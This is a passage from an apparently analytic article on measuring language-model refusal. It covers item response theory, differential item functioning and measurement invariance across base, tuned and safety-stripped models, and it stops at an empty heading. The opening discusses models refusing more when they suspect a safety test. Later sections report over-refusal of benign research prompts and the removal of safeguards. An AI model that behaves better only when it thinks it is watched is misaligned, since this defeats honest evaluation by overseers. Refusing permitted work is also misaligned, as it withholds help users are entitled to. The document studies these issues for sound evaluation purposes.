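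A difference in how often models suspect a test could by itself distort a comparison of their refusal rates. Suppose two models both refuse 35% of harmful requests when they don't suspect a safety test and 80% when they do. If one suspects a test 10% of the time and the other 50%, their overall refusal rates are 39.5% and 57.5%, even though they refuse equally often when they think a request is real.

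Researchers could look for such a difference by adding the same cue about a test to the prompts for every kind of model and comparing how much refusals change. Inserting sentences into the reasoning, as Zhuang and Aranguri did, works only for models that write out their reasoning.

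## What have psychometric tests on language models found?

Experiments like those on test awareness change one condition and measure the effect on the score. Psychometricians can also analyze existing records of which models declined which prompts. If a single disposition underlies refusals across all the prompts, these records should show a simple pattern, and several teams have checked whether they do. Nearly all of them studied only instruction-tuned chat models, which are the easiest case. If a refusal score has no single meaning among those models, it is unlikely to have one when base or stripped models are included.

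### Does HarmBench measure one disposition?

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed results from 81 models in HELM Safety, a public set of safety benchmarks hosted at Stanford. Four of its five datasets could plausibly measure a tendency to decline harmful requests. Three of these were saturated, meaning that almost every model passed almost every prompt, so the datasets no longer distinguished between the models tested. Their average pass rates were between 92% and 94%. Only HarmBench, with an average of 67%, had enough variation to analyse.

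Two language models had scored every HarmBench response on a five-point rubric. Stewart and colleagues counted a response as a pass only if both models gave it a perfect score. They dropped two prompts and kept 398: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests set in a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

The team then hid a fifth of the results, fitted several item response theory (IRT) models to the rest, and compared how well each one predicted the hidden results. They measured this with log-loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the statistical model assigned to the actual result. A lower log-loss means better predictions. Predicting a 67% chance of a pass every time would give a log-loss of about 0.63.

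| Statistical model | Log-loss on hidden results |
|---|---|
| One dimension, discrimination free to vary | 0.470 |
| One dimension, equal discrimination | 0.330 |
| One dimension, with a minimum chance of passing each prompt | 0.322 |
| Two to ten dimensions, prompts not sorted in advance | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Three dimensions, equal discrimination | 0.263 |
| Three dimensions (direct, contextual, copyright) | 0.258 |
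| Seven dimensions (one per type of harm) | 0.255 |

Log-losses of 0.322 and 0.258 correspond to typical probabilities of 72% and 77% for the true outcome. The three-dimensional model predicted outcomes better than the best one-dimensional one in all five random splits of the data. Stewart and colleagues conclude that HarmBench's score doesn't isolate one attribute in these models. They don't claim to know the right number of dimensions, since three and seven predict about equally well.

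A model with one dimension and a difficulty for each prompt still achieves more than four fifths of the three-dimensional model's improvement over the constant guess.

#### Copyright

The copyright prompts fit least well with the others. In the three-dimensional model, the dispositions behind direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, but the copyright dimension correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues plausibly suggest that the copyright prompts largely test memory, because whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training. Copyright also caused most of the variation between judge instructions in the HarmBench experiment described earlier.

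When the team removed the copyright prompts, log-loss was 0.293 with one dimension and 0.278 with two. The gap shrank from 0.064 to 0.015, or from about five percentage points of typical probability to one. Two dimensions still gave a lower loss in all five splits, so responses to direct and contextual requests may depend on slightly different dispositions, though a difference this small would hardly matter for many purposes.

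The smaller gap also warrants caution for a technical reason. A statistical model shouldn't fit its training data worse than a special case of itself. Yet the fit indices that the team reports imply a log-likelihood of about −12,000 for the one-dimensional model with free discrimination, against −8,100 for its special case with equal discrimination. The fitting method, an approximation called variational inference, evidently missed the best solution. The simpler equal-discrimination models show nearly the same gap on the full benchmark (0.330 against 0.263), so the case against one dimension there looks sound. However, the 0.015 gap relies on the same kind of one-dimensional model that fitted badly before.

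### Do prompts work the same way for different developers?

Stewart and colleagues also looked for differential item functioning (DIF), in which models with equal dispositions pass a prompt at different rates depending on their group. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic, and 48 closed models with 33 whose weights are mostly open.

Their main method, the Mantel-Haenszel test, sorts the models into three bands by estimated disposition. It compares the two groups' odds of passing a prompt within each band, then combines the results into one odds ratio. To set a strict cutoff, the team simulated 5,000 tables with no DIF and recorded the most extreme prompt in each. They flagged a prompt only if it was more extreme than 95% of those. They also report a looser cutoff, set separately for each prompt, which about 5% of prompts should exceed by chance.

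| Models matched on | Prompts | OpenAI v. Anthropic: strict | OpenAI v. Anthropic: loose | Closed v. open: strict | Closed v. open: loose | Expected by chance: loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole benchmark | 398 | 13 | 94 | 0 | 41 | 20 |
| Direct requests | 199 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 13 | 10 |
| Contextual requests | 99 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Copyright | 100 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 16 | 5 |

Thirteen prompts behaved differently for the two developers when the team matched models on the whole benchmark, but only one did when the team matched them separately on each type of prompt. Mixing several dispositions in one score could produce this pattern. Suppose one developer's models are stronger on copyright and weaker on direct requests, and the other's are the reverse. Two models with the same total would then differ on both types of prompt, so many prompts would look biased even if each worked normally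 within its type.

The narrower matching could also hide real differences. It estimates each model's disposition from the same prompts it then tests, so a developer's special treatment of copyright would become part of its models' copyright scores. Stewart and colleagues therefore don't conclude that the developers' models respond alike. When they matched models by type of harm instead, two cybercrime prompts were still flagged.

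#### What an absence of flags shows

Closed models passed 77.6% of the prompts on average and open models passed 50.7%, but no prompt received a strict flag in that comparison. This result does not support the conclusion that the benchmark works identically for both groups, or that the 27-point gap is a real difference in disposition.

The test had little power to detect DIF in a single prompt. Suppose a prompt were severely biased, so that closed models passed it 80% of the time and open models with equal dispositions passed it 50% of the time. With 48 closed and 33 open models, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points, so the gap would be 2.9 standard errors. Testing 398 prompts at once usually requires a gap of about 3.8 standard errors. Between OpenAI and Anthropic models, the same 30-point gap would be 1.7 standard errors.

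The looser cutoff flagged 41 prompts as differing between closed and open models, about twice the 20 or so expected by chance. This is only weak evidence that some differences exist, because the same few models answered every prompt, so chance alone could produce a count well above 20.

The 27-point gap is uncertain for another reason: DIF tests miss anything that makes every prompt harder for one group.

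### One dominant dimension in ten languages

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about dimensions. The team tested 61 "model configurations" from five companies on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, giving 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 scored each response from 1 (full violation) to 5 (clear refusal), and the team counted a 4 or 5 as safe.

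To check for a single dimension, the team compared eigenvalues, which measure how much of the shared variation each dimension captures. The first was 7.37 times as large as the second, above the threshold of 3 they had set for using a single scale. They conclude that models refuse different types of harmful requests mainly through a shared mechanism. On a second dataset, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

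The study then treats languages as the groups in a DIF analysis. Its formula for the chance of a safe response extends the two-parameter model:

*P*(safe) = *σ*(*α*[(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

Here *θ* is a model's disposition in English, and *δ* is the change in that disposition in another language. *β* is the prompt's difficulty in English, and *γ* is the extra difficulty of a language as a whole. *τ* is the remaining extra difficulty of one prompt in one language, which is the DIF. In English, *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are all zero.

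#### Finding anchors

Zhang and colleagues needed anchor items to separate *γ* from *τ*, because a language that is harder overall looks the same as a gap in every prompt. They discarded prompts with safe-response rates below 5% or above 95%. They measured how much each remaining prompt's behaviour differed between English and the other languages, and kept the 40 with the smallest differences as anchors.

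These anchors are better than the other prompts but far from perfect. In a separate test, the average anchor still showed DIF in three of the nine other languages, while the average for the other candidates was 5.6 languages. A standard procedure that removes biased prompts round by round left no anchors.

The team also tested its method on simulated data, where it knew which prompts were biased. With a realistic mix of gaps affecting 40% of prompts, 17% of the chosen anchors were biased, compared with 40% for random choice. But when half the prompts were biased, all in the same direction, 60% of the anchors were biased, compared with 50% for random choice, because the method treated the biased half as the normal one. This is worrying for comparisons with base models, because a tendency to miss requests would probably shift most prompts in the same direction.

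#### Gaps between languages

With these anchors, the team found that 44% of the other prompts in Javanese had a prompt-specific gap larger than the language's overall effect, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Large gaps were most common for prompts about weapons and physical crimes such as theft.

Some of them had mundane causes. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", which made a request for help with theft harmless. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ* overall, but severe translation errors were common among the most extreme cases.

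For 22 of the 61 configurations, including all those of xAI's Grok models, English was the least safe language. The team checked whether Grok gave fewer unsafe responses in other languages merely because it understood them less well, as apparently happened with Mistral in *SORRY-Bench*. They found a failure to understand in only 2.2% of Grok's responses, and correcting for these changed the rate of unsafe responses by less than one percentage point.

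The formula also assumes metric invariance, meaning that a prompt's discrimination, *α*, has the same value in every language. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, give some reason to doubt this. They fitted separate IRT models to each language version of two ability tests, using about 100 instruction-tuned models. On school mathematics, agreement between languages was moderate on which questions were hard (0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1) but very low on which ones separated strong models from weak ones (0.19). Refusal prompts may behave differently, but equal discrimination cannot be taken for granted.

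### Why do the studies disagree?

The two groups disagree partly because they asked different questions. Zhang and colleagues asked whether one dimension dominates, and Stewart and colleagues asked whether using more than one improves predictions. One dimension can dominate while others still improve predictions.

A test that measures two correlated dispositions can still have a high ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second. If two equal-sized groups of prompts each reflect a different disposition, and the dispositions have a correlation of *r*, the ratio is (1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*), ignoring chance variation. For HarmBench's direct and contextual requests, *r* is 0.785, so the ratio would be 8.3, which is higher than the 7.37 that Zhang and colleagues took as strong evidence for a single dimension. Under the same assumptions, XSafety's ratio of 3.31 would correspond to a correlation of only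 0.54.

The prompts differed too. A quarter of HarmBench's prompts are about copyright, which the policy that MultiJail's judge applied does not mention. Without those prompts, HarmBench comes much closer to measuring a single dimension.

The studies also treated partial answers differently. GPT-5.2 gives a score of 4 to responses that refuse the harmful part and give only general information, and Zhang and colleagues counted these responses as safe. Stewart and colleagues failed any response that either judge gave less than a perfect score. A tendency to give careful partial answers could lower a model's score in the second study without affecting it in the first.

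#### Sixteen models counted as 61

The biggest difference may be in the test-takers. The 61 configurations came from only 16 models, most of which the team ran at four different settings for randomness. (The paper calls these 16 "base models", meaning the underlying models. All of them are tuned.)

The settings made little difference to a model's estimated disposition, which correlated at 0.997 between configurations of the same model. By the formula for clustered samples used earlier, the effective sample size is 61 / (1 + 2.8 × 0.997), or about 16. Even these 16 are not independent, since six are versions of Gemini and four are versions of Grok.

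Zhang and colleagues addressed this by refitting their IRT model with one configuration of each language model. The estimated dispositions barely changed, and English was the least safe language for six of the 16 models, nearly the same share as before. This shows that the extra configurations did not distort the estimates, but 16 models may still be too few to reveal a second dimension.

The mix of models could also make one dimension look dominant. Grok's unsafe-response rates reached 28.1%, while no other company's model exceeded 11.8%. If the main contrast in the data is between Grok and the other models, a single dimension will explain most of the variation. The 81 models in HELM Safety come from many more developers, so subtler differences are more likely to appear.

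Averaging over more responses also reduces random noise, so the main dimension stands out more clearly. In a simulation with only one true dimension, Zhang and colleagues found that the first component captured 24% of the variation with one response per prompt and 73% with ten. Stewart and colleagues used one published score for each model and prompt.

#### Evidence from eight benchmarks

A larger study suggests that refusal benchmarks share much of what they measure, though this may not be quite what their names imply. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks and used 134 of the models to look for shared dimensions. They estimated each model's disposition on each benchmark and analysed how the eight estimates varied together.

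A single dimension fitted the data poorly and explained 47% of the variation, while three dimensions explained 77%. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench belonged to the same dimension and correlated at 0.89, so models that refuse more on one generally refuse more on the other.

Both also correlated between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, a test of whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. Models that decline harmful requests more often also tend to decline harmless ones more often. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the shared dimension "refusal strictness", which is broader than a disposition to decline harmful requests. A model could raise its HarmBench score by refusing all kinds of requests more often.

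AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, fell on a different dimension, along with a health benchmark. The team labels that dimension "contextual harm". But these were the only two benchmarks scored by matching strings of text, so the shared dimension may partly reflect the scoring rule. The team warns that its labels summarise statistical patterns and are not validated constructs. It is also more confident that there are at least two dimensions than that there are three, because one of its criteria indicated two.

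Among tuned chat models, refusals of harmful requests share a substantial common factor. How purely a benchmark measures that factor depends on the prompts and very likely on the judge. Configural invariance across tuned, base and modified models would require the same factor to exist in all three, but none of these studies looked for it in base or modified models.

### Rankings that depend on a few points

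Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, have the best data on how much prompts that favour one group of models affect rankings, though the data come from tests of ability rather than refusal. For each of five benchmarks, they used results from between 1,823 and 5,000 models, and they compared five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi.

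They split the models into two halves, keeping each uploader's models together. In one half, they estimated how strongly each question favoured particular families after accounting for ability. They kept the half of the questions with the least DIF, weighted them to preserve the original mix of topics and difficulty, and used them to score the other half of the models. Then they swapped the halves.

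Any shorter test will rank some models differently, so they repeated the scoring with 1,000 random selections of questions of the same length and mix. The table shows how often the order changed for pairs of models from different families that originally scored within one percentage point of each other.

| Benchmark | Reversed with low-DIF questions | Reversed with random questions |
|---|---|---|
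| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

In four of the five benchmarks, choosing low-DIF questions reversed far more close pairs of models than choosing questions at random did. Models of the same family also changed places about 10 percentage points more often than under random selection, so differences between families don't explain the whole effect. When Zheng and Yang adjusted for ability with another method, the excess over random selection in those four benchmarks fell from 17–29 points to 8–23 points.

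The overall rankings changed little. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families reversed, and no family gained consistently across the benchmarks. The low-DIF rankings are not necessarily more accurate, because a question that favours one family may measure a real skill that family has, and removing it would make the test narrower.

The study suggests that a one-point difference in refusal scores between two developers' models is suspect, while a 40-point difference is less of a concern. But it examined differential item functioning (DIF) in particular questions, not a bias common to all of them, so its reassuring result about overall rankings can't be extended to base and stripped models.

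### Too few models, too closely related

Tests on language models usually have many more questions than test-takers, the reverse of school tests. Stewart and colleagues used 81 models and 398 prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Do-Not-Answer* dataset is an extreme case, with six old models and 938 prompts.

Discrimination is especially hard to estimate from so few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their language models at random into two halves, fitted an IRT model to each, and picked the 25 prompts with the highest estimated discrimination in the first half. In the second half, these prompts kept on average only 28% of that discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding priors that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

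The two random halves came from the same population, so the drop was due to chance. A similar difference between base and tuned models would therefore be poor evidence that metric invariance fails.

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem more generally with 18,000 simulated conditions based on six real benchmarks. Traditional fitting methods sometimes failed on large benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or the models' abilities were not normally distributed. A pool of base, tuned and stripped models would probably be small, and its distribution would probably not be normal because the three groups' refusal rates would cluster near different points of the scale.

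Including related models in a sample further reduces the information it provides. HELM Safety lists some models twice, such as Claude Opus 4 with and without extended reasoning. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), which used a 240-item questionnaire, repeated its analysis leaving out each developer's models in turn. Without OpenAI's four models, the similarity of the weakest dimension fell to 0.611, below the usual standard of 0.95 for calling two dimensions the same, so four of the 25 models had largely determined what that dimension was.

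The same dependence affects DIF tests. If a company trains all its models on the same set of refusals, a quirk in that set will appear in all of them. Eleven models may then show the same bias on a prompt, but that is closer to one observation of the company's training than to eleven.

### Groups with no variation

Adding more models doesn't help if they all respond the same way. In IRT, a prompt's information about a model is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *a* is the prompt's discrimination and *P* is the model's chance of passing. *P*(1 − *P*) is 0.25 when *P* is 50% and about 0.01 when *P* is 99%. For the same discrimination, a prompt that a model almost always passes is therefore about 25 times less informative than one it passes half the time.

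Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* that IRT can still separate models with scores near the maximum. On the Anthropic Red Team dataset, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated dispositions ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Two models scoring 95.7% and 99.9% could differ by nearly five units.

The order of two such models is probably right, because those scores correspond to 43 unsafe responses and one unsafe response on 1,000 prompts. The distance between them is much less certain, because it depends on a single failure by the better model and on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape far from most of the data. Comparing averages between kinds of model requires both the order and the distances to be reliable.

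Safety-stripped models create the same problem at the other end. Suppose 30 stripped models all have a disposition of *θ* = −3, and a prompt has difficulty *b* = 0. If the prompt's discrimination is 1.5, each model refuses 1.1% of the time, and there is a 72% chance that none of the 30 refuses. If it is 3, each refuses 0.01% of the time, and almost certainly none does. An analyst who sees no refusals can't tell which discrimination the prompt has, so can't test whether it has the same loading in stripped models as in tuned ones.

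Stewart and colleagues point out that saturation also depends on the group of models tested, so a dataset that is too easy for current models may still measure weaker ones well. Its loadings could therefore be measurable in base models but not in tuned ones.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have tested a refusal score for measurement invariance across base, instruction-tuned and safety-stripped models. The HELM Safety list contains no base or stripped models, and Zhang and colleagues tested only commercial chat models. Zheng and Yang included some "uncensored" models, but they grouped models by family and excluded such derivatives from one check. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared abliterated models with others, but they had only three abliterated models, far too few to estimate loadings.

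Formal invariance tests on language models exist for personality questionnaires. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared people with simulated versions of people. Even configural invariance depended on the language model and the information researchers gave it about each person. The expected structure appeared in full with some combinations, only after researchers removed items with others, and not at all in at least one case.

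The closest comparison of base and tuned models also concerns personality. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether the relationships between directions in the models' internal activity that correspond to personality scales resemble the relationships between those scales in people. The model and human patterns correlated at 0.66 in the instruction-tuned Qwen 14B and at 0.13 in its base version. None of the seven base models exceeded 0.14.

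Small tuned models, with up to 3 billion parameters, also showed almost no human-like personality structure, so tuning alone did not produce it. The base model results show that a psychological structure found in a tuned model can be nearly absent from the base model it came from. A configural test of refusal would have to rule this out. The results don't show that base models lack a disposition to refuse.

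## Which comparisons are legitimate, and what must be shown first?

Nobody appears to have tested whether refusal scores measure the same thing across base, tuned and modified models, but many useful comparisons don't depend on that test. How much evidence a comparison needs depends on what the analyst wants to conclude.

### One set of responses, three different gaps

Suppose researchers give the same 100 harmful prompts to a base model, its instruction-tuned version and a copy of the tuned version with its safeguards removed, and a judge classifies every response correctly.

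| Response | Base | Tuned | Stripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 30 | 85 | 2 |
| Safe answer | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Off-topic or incoherent text | 40 | 0 | 8 |
| Compliant but unusable | 20 | 2 | 30 |
| Compliant and usable | 10 | 8 | 60 |

The base and tuned models differ by 55 points on refusal (30% against 85%), 20 points on compliance (30% against 10%) and 2 points on usable harm (10% against 8%). With only 100 prompts, the 2-point gap has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the researchers could not tell which model tends to give more usable help. Under a rule like *SORRY-Bench*'s, which counts everything short of substantial help as refusal, the base model could score 90% on refusal and the tuned model 92%.

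The base model treated only 60 of the 100 prompts as requests and refused half of those, while the tuned model treated all 100 as requests and refused 85%. The gap in refusal rates is therefore 55 points across all prompts, but 35 points among the prompts each model treated as requests. The two gaps differ because the base model often did something other than refuse or comply.

Differences in ability also affect the comparison. Only a third of the base model's compliant answers were usable, compared with 80% of the tuned model's. At 80%, the base model would have given 24 usable answers, and the gap in usable harmful answers would have been 16 points, with no change in how often it complied.

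The tuned and stripped models differ by 83 points in refusal, 80 in compliance and 52 in usable harm. All three gaps support the conclusion that stripping made the model more dangerous on these prompts, but the size of the effect depends on the measure.

### Descriptive claims and claims about a disposition

"The tuned model refused 85 of these 100 prompts" describes a test result. This claim requires accurate coding and a full account of the test conditions, but it doesn't require invariance, because it doesn't try to explain the responses. "The tuned model is more disposed to refuse than the base model" explains the responses by an attribute that both models supposedly have. An analyst who makes this second claim must show invariance, meaning that the score reflects the attribute in the same way in both models.

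Descriptive claims are often enough. A company choosing a model for its customers may only want to know how often each candidate gives usable harmful help, not why. But such a claim covers only the prompts and conditions tested, or a wider population that they fairly represent. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2025) tested the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking for censorship. It had added questions since an earlier report, and warned that the two reports' scores were "not directly comparable".

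The table lists five common claims and the evidence that each one needs.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A count of coded responses on fixed prompts | "The base model refused 30 of these 100 prompts." | The prompts, format, settings, number of attempts and coding rule, plus the judge's error rates for this model. No invariance. |
| A change within one lineage | "The new version refuses more often than the old one." | The same evidence for both versions under identical conditions. To attribute the change to willingness: harmless control prompts and a check that ability is unchanged. To attribute it to a training method: several copies modified independently. |
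| A ranking of tuned models | "Model A is more inclined to refuse harmful requests than Model B." | A common factor in tuned models, harmless controls, the same kind of access to each model, and an order that survives reasonable changes of prompts, judge and system prompt. |
| A difference in refusal disposition between base and tuned models | "Tuning strengthened the disposition to refuse." | Configural, metric and scalar invariance, anchors supported by evidence beyond the scores, and the rate at which each model treats prompts as requests, in several formats. |
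| A forecast of agent behaviour from chat | "This model will refuse harmful tasks when it has tools." | Chat and agent scores for similar models with the same scaffold and tools, and accurate forecasts for models left out of the analysis. |

The size of the gap between scores also matters for rankings, because models within a point of each other often swap ranks when the questions change.

Forecasting agent behaviour from chat scores doesn't strictly require invariance. The forecast could be accurate even if the two tests measured different things, as long as the relationship between their scores were stable. So far it looks unstable, because models that refuse equally often in chat can differ twofold in how often they make unsafe tool calls. The forecast also has to specify the scaffold. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the test-taker in an agent benchmark as the combination of model and scaffold,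 so a forecast that works for one scaffold could fail for another.

### What control prompts reveal

Comparing overall refusal rates can mislead even when all the models are tuned. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models for help with protein design. The 141 prompts form 47 sets of three, and within each set the task stays the same while the target protein changes. The target is a human protein in the benign version, a protein from a dangerous pathogen in the borderline version, and a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls in the dual-use version. Each model responded to each prompt five times.

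The team also wrote 15 must-refuse prompts as a second control. These prompts ask openly for something harmful and have no defensive or medical purpose. If two models rarely refuse ordinary research requests but only one of them refuses these prompts, their low refusal rates have different causes.

Overall refusal rates on the 141 main prompts ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. The table shows six of the models. Its last column gives Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones. A J of 1 means the model discriminates perfectly between the two kinds of prompt, and 0 means it doesn't discriminate at all.

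| Model | All main prompts | Benign | Dual-use | Must-refuse | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.01 |

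Kimi had the highest refusal rate, but it refused harmless research requests almost as often as the other requests, so its rate mostly reflects a general reluctance to help with this subject. Grok ranked seventh by refusal rate but first by J.

Gemini and DeepSeek both look permissive on the main prompts, but they differ on the must-refuse prompts, where Gemini refused 96% of the time and DeepSeek refused once in 75 attempts. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 also refused only once each.

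Youden's J is better than a raw refusal rate, but it depends on which prompts an analyst thinks a model should refuse. When Weidener and colleagues replaced the dual-use prompts with must-refuse ones, J rose from 0.06 to 0.89 for Nemotron 3 Super and fell from 0.38 to 0.06 for GPT-5.4 Mini. Whether a model should refuse the dual-use prompts is debatable, because they have a legitimate research context. One asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which might be useful in a treatment. Grok's first place therefore depends on a contestable definition of correct behaviour. J also ignores partial help, which made up 64% of Gemini's responses to dual-use prompts.

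Weidener and colleagues first define refusal as direct refusals plus non-responsive answers, but their main results count direct and indirect refusals. For GPT-5.4 Mini on dual-use prompts, the refusal rate is 31% under the first definition and 42% under the second.

#### A change of version, and a change of filter

The study also gives a good example of a claim about one lineage. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 23 prompts changed from mostly answered to mostly refused, and none changed the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a result this one-sided would have a chance of about one in four million. Of the 23 prompts, 21 were benign. Refusal of dual-use prompts was already at 100%, so the new version refused more without getting better at distinguishing dual-use prompts from benign ones.

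It is less certain that the model itself changed. On the must-refuse prompts, every refusal from an Anthropic model was a notice from a content filter, as were most refusals in a follow-up test. Weidener and colleagues therefore treat Anthropic's refusal rates as a property of the company's service, meaning the model plus any filters around it. The filter, the model's weights or both may have changed between versions.

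The follow-up tested five models on 36 of the prompts with different system prompts. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the time with the study's normal system prompt. It refused 86.7% of the time when the system prompt said to decline anything that could plausibly help someone develop harmful biological agents, a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6's 80.6%. A ranking of these models by refusal rate therefore holds only for a stated system prompt.

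#### One number or two?

Researchers can report refusals of harmful and harmless prompts separately or combine them. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark about risks to national security and public safety, pairs each of its 500 adversarial prompts with a benign version and reports separate scores out of 100 for risk and over-refusal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 for risk and 22 for over-refusal, while o1 scored 22 and 5. Because the scores are separate, a reader can see that neither model is better on both.

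Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that averages how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. This prevents a model that refuses everything from coming first, but models that behave differently can still get the same score. If refusals counted twice as much as helpfulness, a model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 80, and so would a model that refused 75% and answered 90%.

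### Is invariance really necessary?

Psychometricians disagree about whether groups can be compared without invariance. Much of the argument concerns international surveys of people's values, but it also applies to refusal scores.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that much apparent non-invariance is an arithmetic result of survey scales having a top and a bottom. When a group's average is close to either end, its answers have little room to vary, so the items seem to be related differently than in a group near the middle, even if everyone understands them the same way.

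Refusal benchmarks have the same problem. Suppose a prompt has discrimination *a* = 1.5 and difficulty *b* = 0 in two groups of models. In the first group, centred on *θ* = 0, moving from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the chance of refusal from 32% to 68%, or 36 points. In the second, centred on *θ* = 3, moving from 2.5 to 3.5 raises it from 97.7% to 99.5%, or less than 2 points. An analyst who fitted straight lines would estimate a loading about 20 times as large in the first group and conclude that metric invariance had failed, even though the prompt has the same discrimination and difficulty in both.

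This is a strong argument against ordinary factor analysis of refusal rates near 0% or 100%, but a weaker one against testing invariance at all, because item response theory (IRT) already accounts for the curved relationship between a model's tendency to refuse and its probability of refusing.

In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2023), Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply that several of Welzel and colleagues' key arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. They object, for example, that Welzel and colleagues treat measures of values as formative without enough theoretical justification. In a formative measure, the items make up the attribute by definition, as the prices of chosen goods make up a cost-of-living index. In a reflective measure, the attribute causes the responses, as a disposition to refuse would cause refusals.

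A refusal rate can be a summary index or a measure of an underlying disposition. A regulator could choose 100 requests that it wants models to refuse and define an index as the share refused. It could then compare any models on that index, including base models, without testing for measurement invariance. It would have to justify its choice of requests, much as statisticians justify the goods in a price index, and it could not use the index as evidence that one underlying disposition explains the scores.

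Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023), in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*, object more generally that groups can be compared meaningfully without invariance, although the difference between them can then be defined in more than one way. They see no reason to prefer partial invariance, which lets the parameters of biased items differ between groups, to the alternatives.

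Suppose a test has ten equally informative prompts. Tuned models appear one unit more disposed to refuse than base models on eight of them, and three units more disposed on the other two, which concern weapons. An analyst who treats the weapons prompts as biased would estimate the difference at 1 unit, and one who averages over all ten would estimate it at 1.4. If developers trained the tuned models especially hard to refuse weapons requests, the extra difference is arguably part of the disposition and belongs in the estimate, but it doesn't belong there if base models often misread those two prompts. The analyst can't settle this from the scores alone and has to decide what the construct includes.

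Partial invariance can justify comparing average dispositions when a minority of prompts work differently across models, provided there is independent reason to trust the others. It can't make raw refusal rates comparable or correct a shift that affects every prompt.

In *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, Bratt considers invariance valuable but not strictly necessary, and accepts ordinary combined scores for describing group differences. That seems right for refusal counts, but it doesn't help establish that tuned models are more disposed to refuse than base models. In the invented example, the base model's 40 off-topic texts are not an artefact of the scale, and under any definition they aren't evidence about how it responds to requests.

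### A study that could compare dispositions

A well-designed study could show whether refusal can be measured on one scale across base, tuned and stripped models, though no single experiment would settle the question for all models.

#### Models

The study would need many separate lineages, each with a base, a tuned and a stripped version. Adding copies from the same lineage helps less than adding lineages. With 20 lineages, three copies of each kind and a correlation of 0.8 between copies, each group has 60 models but an effective sample size of about 23 (60 / (1 + 2 × 0.8)). The copies still show how much the result of a modification varies. Before starting, the team should simulate data to check whether a sample this small could detect the differences that matter.

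Matched versions of a model share their pretraining, so the base, tuned and modified groups are not independent samples. Psychometricians face the same problem when they test the same people twice. They fit one statistical model to both occasions and allow a person's errors on the same item to be correlated across the two. The team could treat the versions in a lineage like repeated tests of one person.

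All the models should run without external filters, in several prompt formats chosen beforehand.

#### Response codes

Judges should use the same codes for every kind of model:

- declines because of harm
- declines because of inability
- declines without giving a reason
- gives a safe answer
- writes something off-topic or incoherent
- complies, but unusably
- complies usably

Detailed rubrics would make the last two easier to separate. *FORTRESS* has a rubric for each prompt, with four to seven yes-or-no questions. People should label a random sample of responses from each group of models (base, tuned and stripped) so that the team can estimate the judge's errors separately for each group.

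#### Prompts

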